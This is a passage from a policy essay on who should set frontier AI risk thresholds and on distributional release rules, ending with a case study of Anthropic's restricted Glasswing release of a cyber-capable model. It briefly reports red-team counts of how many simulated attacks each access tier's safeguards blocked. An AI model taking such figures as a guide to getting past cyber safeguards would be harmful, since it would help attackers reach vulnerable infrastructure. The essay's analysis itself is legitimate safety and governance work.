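Neither result can be turned into a risk threshold. Someone who wants AI to be "proven safe" might accept a 1 in a million chance of disaster, or no chance at all. Answers also depend on wording, and most respondents have probably never had to weigh such a risk against a possible cure for a relative's illness. But Pew's results show that the people who know most about AI also expect to gain much more from it than the public does. That expectation, as well as their knowledge, may influence what risk they consider worthwhile.

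### Experts on who should set thresholds

In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked experts who should set the limits. They invited 379 people, most of them from a network that advises the OECD, an organization of mainly rich countries. Of these, 166 took part in September and October 2024, and 116 finished. Participants rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

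| Who should set thresholds? | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Panels of governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people | 1.08 |
| Governments and companies together | −0.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| Companies alone for now, and governments eventually | −1.03 |
| Companies alone | −1.43 |

The experts came closest to rejecting the arrangement that most resembles current practice. They agreed strongly that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set (average 1.54) and that companies might play down risks to stay below them (average 1.44). They also wanted outsiders to be able to verify whether a model had crossed a threshold.

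Participants were less enthusiastic about input from ordinary people. When asked whose input should count, they gave academic and research institutions a score of 1.43, civil society groups 1.28, AI companies 1.12, the people most affected 1.04 and the general public 0.66. Some warned that members of the public, including those most affected, often lack the technical knowledge to contribute much. The gap between companies and affected people is small, and Schuett and colleagues did not test whether such differences were statistically significant.

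The sample also limits what the survey can show. Almost half of those who gave their location lived in the United States or Britain, and nearly two thirds were men. The researchers ran an open consultation alongside the survey, but only 45 people took part, and they had to log in to a website. The researchers also point out that asking so many questions about thresholds may have led participants to think thresholds were a good idea. The results are reasonable evidence that AI policy experts don't want companies to decide alone, but weak evidence of what people in exposed towns or poor countries want.

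### Panels, regulators and people in other countries

A panel chosen by lottery can give ordinary people time to learn about a difficult subject. In 2021 organizers brought together 100 people from around the world to discuss climate change before the UN summit in Glasgow. The people who run the leading American AI companies now make most of the decisions about AI. If a similar panel on AI matched the world's population, about four of its members would be American. But a panel of 100 might include nobody from a small group that is exposed to the risk, and governments were free to ignore the climate panel's advice.

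A regulator can turn a limit into an order and impose penalties, and voters can hold it to account, at least indirectly. But as Southaven shows, officials may side with a company because they want jobs or a military advantage, so it matters who can challenge a decision as well as who makes it. The Clean Air Act let the NAACP go to court when the regulator didn't act. But under California's frontier AI law, only the attorney general can seek penalties, so residents who thought a developer had broken its own safety framework could not enforce the law themselves.

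Local control works best when a hazard is in a fixed place. Finland lets a municipality veto a nuclear facility, and the council of Eurajoki agreed in 2000 to host a store for spent nuclear fuel. American voters have similar power over some AI infrastructure. Harress reports that they overwhelmingly rejected data center projects and initiatives on November 3, 2026. Nobody could hold the same kind of vote on a model, because the harm it causes could occur in any town in the world.

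The families across the state line from Southaven have a small version of this problem, because they breathe the exhaust but can't vote for the Mississippi officials who allowed it. They and the company are still under the same federal courts. A farmer in West Africa who might catch an engineered virus shares neither a government nor a court with an American AI developer, and about 96% of the world's people live outside the United States.

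The Espoo Convention is a partial model for including people abroad in decisions. Its members must notify and consult neighboring countries before approving projects, such as nuclear power stations, that could cause significant environmental damage across a border. The United States signed the treaty but never ratified it. With frontier AI, every country might count as a neighbor, and giving each one a veto would let a single government stop any release. A duty to inform and consult would be more practical, though much weaker.

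The EU can demand more than consultation because American developers want to sell there. Poorer countries with small markets have far less leverage. In 2025, the UN created a 40-member scientific panel on AI. The panel cannot approve or block a model, but it could at least examine risks to people whose governments lack their own AI experts.

### The case for experts and for speed

Experts can spot flaws in a biological test that a well-informed citizen would miss, and some of the evidence is too dangerous to share widely. Public participation can also produce bad decisions. A majority might demand useless safeguards against a frightening but unlikely scenario, or readily accept a danger that falls on someone else.

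The other difficulty is that public panels take time. The climate panel met for about eleven weeks, and a frontier developer may release several models in a year. If a new model could find flaws in hospital software, defenders might need it within days, before attackers got a similar one. Waiting for a panel could endanger the patients it was meant to protect.

These are good reasons not to hold a public inquiry into every release, but weaker reasons for letting companies set the limits, because a limit can stay in place across many models. A public body could spend several months deciding how much risk people should face and which benefits would justify it. Experts could then quickly apply its decision to each new model.

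The argument from speed is also stronger for stopping a release than for starting one. A company that pauses a model for a week to investigate a warning can usually resume afterwards, but it can't undo a hurried release of the weights.

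## Should capability thresholds and deployment decisions include distributional criteria?

A distributional criterion is a decision rule that depends on how risks and benefits are spread among people as well as on their totals. Such criteria are better suited to decisions about safeguards and releases than to capability thresholds, because a threshold describes what a model can do, which does not depend on who is harmed.

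### Where exposure fits in a framework

Suppose a capability threshold is the ability to take over a water plant's control software. A tester can check whether a model has this ability without knowing which towns depend on such plants, but the developer needs to know that when it decides which attacks to plan for, which safeguards to require, and who should get the model first. A developer that plans only for an attack on a national power grid may never think of paying for repairs at small water plants.

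The wording of a threshold can protect some potential victims better than others. In the 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, one way for a model to reach the "High" level in cybersecurity is to automate whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets". Well before it can do that, a model might be able to break into a clinic that runs unsupported software. A developer could address this by including such software in its tests, and the threshold would still describe only a capability.

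Exposure can also affect a capability threshold indirectly if a company derives the threshold from a limit on risk, as Koessler and colleagues recommend. Suppose a model that succeeds in 20% of simulated attacks would create the risks in release B, where one million people each face a 1 in 100,000 yearly risk of death, and that risk rises in proportion to the success rate. The threshold would be a 40% success rate if the company limited average risk to 1 in 5 million, but 10% if it limited each person's risk to 1 in 200,000. Koessler and colleagues note that the criteria people choose for accepting risk can reflect an ethical viewpoint that they rarely state. They think risk thresholds lean towards maximizing overall welfare, but that regulators can build fairness into their design.

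### Five possible rules

| Rule | What the developer must do | Main data it needs | Where the idea comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report risk by group | Publish a rough estimate of the risk to each exposed group | Who is exposed, how badly, and how well they could recover | Guidance on AI risk |
| Cap the highest group risk | Keep the risk to the most exposed group below a fixed limit | A numerical estimate for that group, covering all relevant models | Safety regulation |
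| Weight harms | Show that the benefits exceed the harms when losses to worse-off people count for more | The size of each gain and loss, and who is worse off | Government cost-benefit analysis |
| Benefit or protect | Show that the exposed people would be no worse off overall | The direction and rough size of the change for that group | Risk ethics |
| Compensate | Set aside enough money for the people harmed | The size of possible losses, and who could claim | Nuclear liability |

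AI developers already have guidance that resembles the reporting rule. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman et al., 2025) advises them to identify foreseeable impacts on groups, including people vulnerable to disproportionate harm. It also advises them to update this work when they decide whether to proceed with a major stage of development or a release, and to tell affected communities about the risks where appropriate. The guidance is voluntary. A developer could follow it, find that a release would endanger rural hospitals, and release the model anyway, but outsiders would at least know enough to object. A company could weaken the report by describing groups broadly, such as "hospital patients" instead of patients in towns with only one hospital. That would be harder if it had to name the groups before it tested the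 model.

A cap on the risk to any one group could stop a release, adapting the limits on individual risk that regulators use for chemical plants and reactors. To be effective, it would have to cover the combined risk from all available models, because small increases add up. Companies are also far from having the numbers this requires. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, all twelve frameworks scored below 25% on defining how much risk the company would tolerate overall, let alone for each group.

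Distributional weights come from welfare economics and would mainly make safeguards for poor people look like better value. But they multiply benefits as well as harms. If a dollar counts ten times as much for a poor patient, a developer could use a claim of $10 million in future medical benefits for such patients to offset $100 million of harm to richer people. Claimed benefits should therefore meet the same standard of evidence as harms.

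The rule that exposed people must get a benefit or protection follows from Hansson's idea of a fair exchange of risks. Under this rule, water companies could get a model before the public does. A developer could get around the rule by counting benefits people would have had anyway, or by offering a software update to a plant that has nobody to install it. The Windfall Clause, a related proposal from 2020, would have AI companies promise to share extremely large profits widely, but it does not link the money to the risks that particular people bear.

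A rule on funded compensation would require the money to be available before a disaster, which liability alone does not. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed in 2024 that AI developers be required to carry liability insurance, and the American nuclear industry's pool is a working model of a larger fund. The rule would mainly change who pays, although an insurer might also insist on better safeguards. A company could undermine it by making the fund too small or the claims process too difficult.

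### A lower total and a worse-off group

Suppose cyberattacks cause an expected loss of $100 million a year. Residents of small towns with outdated systems bear $20 million of it, and everyone else bears $80 million. A developer then releases a model that finds software flaws. Large companies use it to repair their systems, so everyone else's expected loss falls to $45 million. Attackers use it against the towns, whose expected loss rises to $35 million. The total falls to $80 million, so a developer that considered only the total would approve the release.

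The reporting rule would allow this as long as the developer published the increase. A cap of 25 units on the towns' loss would block it. So would the protection rule, because the towns lose 15 more units and get nothing in return.

The weighted result depends on how much more a loss counts when it falls on the towns. If that weight is w, the release passes when

45 + 35w < 80 + 20w

which means w must be below about 2.3. With a weight of 3, the weighted loss rises from 140 to 150 units, so the release fails. Under the η of 1.4 from the 2023 American guidance, the weight would be above 2.3 if the towns' residents earned less than about 55% as much as everyone else.

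The compensation rule would allow the release if someone covered the towns' extra loss. Everyone else gains 35 units, so they could pay 15 and still be 20 ahead. But if the extra loss is a 1% yearly chance of losing 1,500 units, a compensation fund must be able to pay the full 1,500.

Now suppose the developer can add a safeguard for the towns. For 2 units a year, it could pay for backups that let the towns recover faster, reducing their loss to 24 units. For 5 units, it could also replace the outdated software and reduce their loss to 18. In the table, the cost of the safeguard falls on everyone else.

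| | No release | Release alone | With backups | With backups and new software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towns' loss | 20 | 35 | 24 | 18 |
| Everyone else's loss | 80 | 45 | 47 | 50 |
| Total | 100 | 80 | 71 | 68 |
| Total with a weight of 3 on the towns | 140 | 150 | 119 | 104 |
| Reporting rule | – | Allows | Allows | Allows |
| Cap of 25 | – | Blocks | Allows | Allows |
| Weight of 3 | – | Blocks | Allows | Allows |
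| Protection rule | – | Blocks | Blocks | Allows |
| Compensation rule | – | Allows if the fund covers 15 extra units | Allows if the fund covers 4 extra units | Allows, with no extra expected loss to cover |

The developer should release the model with both safeguards, which leave the towns and everyone else better off than before. It should finish the work in the towns before the release. If the model came out six months before the new software, the towns would lose money at the higher rate for those six months.

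The full safeguard also produces the lowest total loss, so a developer that cared only about totals should choose it. The rules conflict when protection is expensive. If the full safeguard cost 25 units instead of 5, the total would be 88, more than the 80 for the release alone. The towns would lose 18 units and everyone else 70, so both would still be better off than with no release. A developer that minimized the total would skip the safeguard, even though the protection rule would require it.

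### Who got Claude Mythos Preview first?

Anthropic faced a choice of this kind with Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that is unusually good at finding software flaws and writing code that exploits them. On April 7, 2026, it gave the model to selected organizations instead of releasing it to the public. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), names eleven partners. Nine were technology companies: Microsoft, Google, Amazon Web Services, Apple, NVIDIA, Broadcom, Cisco, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike. The other two were the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source software. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security organizations.

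The security case for the restriction was strong. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated attack on a corporate network, finishing all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts, though the network had no active defenders (Mosk, 2026, *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*). In May, Anthropic said that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent the misuse of such models.

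Restriction can also protect organizations that don't get access. A small water plant is probably safer if neither it nor its attackers have the model than if both do, because the plant may have nobody who could use the model well. The plant also benefits when Microsoft or the Linux developers use the model to fix software it runs.

On June 2, Anthropic added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, its cybersecurity program, including some in power, water, healthcare and communications. NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency were among those that received access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that a successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic, and that for most partners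 a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing partners by how many people an attack could affect is a sensible way to reduce the total risk, but it would pass over a company whose specialized software runs the water plants of a few small towns.

Gorsky (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Game Changer in Cybersecurity*, complains that no African government, operator or university was in the program. The public list can't confirm this, because Anthropic did not name most of the organizations it added in June. Gorsky argues more convincingly that African countries could not train enough defenders before other companies had similar models, some perhaps without safeguards, which Anthropic expected within 6 to 12 months. India also sought fair access to the model for its critical infrastructure, according to a headline quoted in *The fear around Mythos is also self-serving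 AI hype* (Prakash, 2026).

### What the partners fixed

The partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in the first month, according to Anthropic's May update to *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing the model. A later survey of some partners counted at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. Todd (2026) reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that fewer than half of the partners surveyed disclosed how many they had patched.

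Outsiders can follow the repairs more closely in open-source software, where Anthropic reports flaws to each project's maintainers. By May 22, it had reported 1,596 flaws in 281 projects and knew of 97 patches, according to the company dashboard quoted by Openwall (2026). By the end of November, the totals had risen to 5,087 flaws in 680 projects, with 629 confirmed patches, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). If the two tallies are comparable, the share of flaws with a confirmed patch rose from about 6% to 12%. Some maintainers, many of them volunteers, had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

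Critics consider this a poor result. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, objected in June that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without giving details. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 217 fixes among 37,966 findings in Anthropic's public records on November 2. That comparison is too harsh, because most of the findings were not yet public and maintainers can't fix flaws that nobody has reported to them. The records also seem to miss some fixes. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found that they listed 202 fixes in September, while Anthropic's dashboard showed 421. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that the records also leave out fixes that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco make to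 their own products.

Garrity also found that Claude rated 91.5% of one set of flaws as high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% of them that way. There may therefore be fewer serious flaws than Anthropic's early figures suggested. But finding a flaw protects nobody until someone patches it, however serious it is, so the slow repairs are still a weakness.

### What reached organizations without access

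Most outsiders benefited through ordinary software updates. For example, Anthropic used the model to find a since-patched flaw in wolfSSL, a security library that runs on billions of devices. Such updates are little help to a clinic whose software no longer receives official fixes, or to a plant with nobody to install them.

The launch also had an unexpected benefit. Independent researchers, who earn money by finding flaws in companies' products, had no access to the model and had to compete with companies that did. Mosk found that after the launch, researchers who had worked only on those companies' code reported 57% fewer flaws in it and about two and a half times as many in other companies' code.

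Anthropic widened access in stages. In June it announced a public model, Fable 5, that blocked some high-risk cybersecurity requests. In August it let business customers use the newer Mythos 5 to scan their own code. These customers receive a list of flaws and suggested patches but can't ask the model to write an attack, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). The company also offered $35 million in credits for open-source security.

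On October 6, Anthropic opened a "Defense Access" tier to independent researchers and to critical infrastructure operators of any size, including regional hospitals and municipal utilities. Todd reports that in Anthropic's tests this tier still blocked 46 of 50 attempted attacks. A less restricted tier for professional attack testing blocked none, and 34 of the 50 attacks succeeded. These results weaken the case for shutting out small hospitals, since Anthropic can give them defensive help while still blocking most attacks. On October 8, Anthropic launched a service that sends unreviewed reports to open-source projects that ask for them. *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers* (Kovacs, 2026) also describes a program with 11 firms to help defenders of industrial systems.

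The small organizations still had much less time to prepare. If a similar model without safeguards had appeared six months after Anthropic's June forecast, the launch partners would have had about 34 weeks to find and fix flaws, while a hospital that got access on October 6 would have had about eight.

### Did the restriction shift risk to others?

A restricted release could endanger outsiders even if no attacker gets the model. When a company publishes a fix, attackers can compare the old code with the new, find the flaw, and use it against anyone who has not updated. They might also turn from well-defended companies to easier targets.

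Mosk compared 13 large American companies and organizations that had access against Chinese and Russian technology firms that Anthropic's rules excluded. Those with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, relative to the excluded firms, and fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of their flaws within a month, and that share fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to Chinese firms.

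That fall could partly reflect attackers moving to Chinese firms. But Mosk also compared the partners with large firms outside China and found no relative change in the number of exploited flaws. If many attackers had moved to these other firms, the partners' number should have fallen relative to theirs. This is only modest evidence against a shift, because the comparison ends in May and the data do not show which customers installed the fixes or suffered attacks.

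Mosk's results are much better evidence of a gap in protection than of extra attacks on organizations without access. The gap may affect people far from the excluded companies. Gorsky cites an estimate that Huawei, a Chinese firm that could not get the model, built about 70% of Africa's 4G networks. Huawei could use other AI models, but independent tests found them weaker at this work.

### How the five rules would have changed Glasswing

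A reporting rule would have required Anthropic to say in April which kinds of organizations were likely to fall behind. A protection rule could have reserved part of the June expansion for companies that serve small hospitals and utilities, even if an attack on them would affect far fewer than 100 million people. A cap would have been hard to apply because nobody had a good estimate of the risk to any group. Distributional weights might have favored free credits and technical help for poorer countries. A compensation rule would have required a fund in case someone stole or misused the model.

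Access to a model may not protect anyone on its own. According to figures Gorsky cites, Nigeria had 8,352 cybersecurity professionals in 2023 and the United States had 482,985, or roughly one for every 27,000 Nigerians and one for every 700 Americans. A developer that wanted to protect Nigerian hospitals would need to pay for people to test and install repairs as well as for model access. The protection rule should therefore be based on the number of repaired systems rather than the number of user accounts.

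AI companies now help decide which defenders can use the strongest tools. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organizations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access. OpenAI's program is broader than Anthropic's original Glasswing program and verifies applicants' identities. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) describes it as a middle course between a small closed group and a public release, with thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams. Published admission rules would make either program easier to challenge, especially for organizations that can't afford to lobby.

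### Are estimates for separate groups too uncertain?

Estimates of the total risk are already unreliable, and dividing it among groups requires further guesses. How much this uncertainty matters depends on the rule. In the hypothetical release without a safeguard, suppose the towns' extra loss could be anywhere from 5 to 25 units instead of exactly 15. The protection rule would block the release throughout that range. The weighted test would allow it only if the extra loss was below about 12 units. The cap of 25 would allow it only at the very bottom of the range.

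A developer could therefore start with rough reports and a protection rule, and postpone caps and weights until the estimates improve. The protection rule still requires the developer to know whether a group would gain or lose. That may be impossible for a pathogen that does not exist yet, and the developer should say so in its report, because a confident guess could send protective equipment to the wrong people.

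### If everyone would die, what is left to distribute?

Distributional criteria would do very little about the deaths in release C, which has a small chance of killing the whole population. No distributional weight or compensation fund would help anyone in that case. Society needs a limit on the probability of such a disaster, and a developer should not be able to get an exception by treating some group generously.

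The objection is also useful for setting priorities. In a world of 8.2 billion people, a safeguard that reduced the risk of extinction by one in a million would save 8,200 lives on average. Release B would take 820 years to cause that many deaths. If the same experts could work on only one of these problems, they should probably work on reducing the risk of extinction.

Safety frameworks cover cyberattacks and pandemics that most people would survive, and the experts who protect water plants are often not the ones who study how to control AI. Distributional rules should apply to releases that have already met the limit on catastrophic risk, so that no one can justify too much total risk by distributing it fairly.

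### Could caps block models that help the poor?

Distributional criteria could harm the people they are meant to protect if they covered only one kind of risk. Suppose an AI medical assistant would raise one million rural patients' yearly risk of death from cyberattacks by 1 in 100,000 but reduce their risk of death from wrong diagnoses by 3 in 100,000. It would cause 10 deaths a year and prevent 30. A strict cap on cyber risk might block the assistant, in which case 20 more patients would die each year than if it were deployed.

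A good cap would allow a release that lowers the exposed group's overall risk, even when the group is already above the limit. Without this exception, a cap of 15 units in the example with the towns would block the release with the full safeguard, although it reduces their loss from 20 units to 18.

Developers would have a reason to exaggerate benefits to qualify for an exception to a cap on deaths, so they should have to show that the benefits reach the people who bear the risk and depend on the release. A result like that from the Nairobi clinics, with fewer errors but no clear gain for patients, would justify a larger trial but probably not an exception.

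### Why not simply reduce the total?

A death is equally bad whoever dies, so it can seem wrong to spend money on a particular group if the same money would save more people elsewhere. This is a serious objection to any rule that ignores totals. But looking at groups separately can reveal cheap ways to reduce the total. In the example, a developer that never looked at the towns would have missed the full safeguard, which cost 5 units and saved the towns 17.

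When the two aims conflict, a public body should decide in advance how much extra total loss it would accept to protect a group. In the version where the full safeguard costs 25 units, protecting the towns raises total loss by 8 units compared with the release alone. Someone who counts a loss to the towns as at least one and a half times as bad as the same loss to everyone else should choose the safeguard, but someone who counts the losses equally should not.
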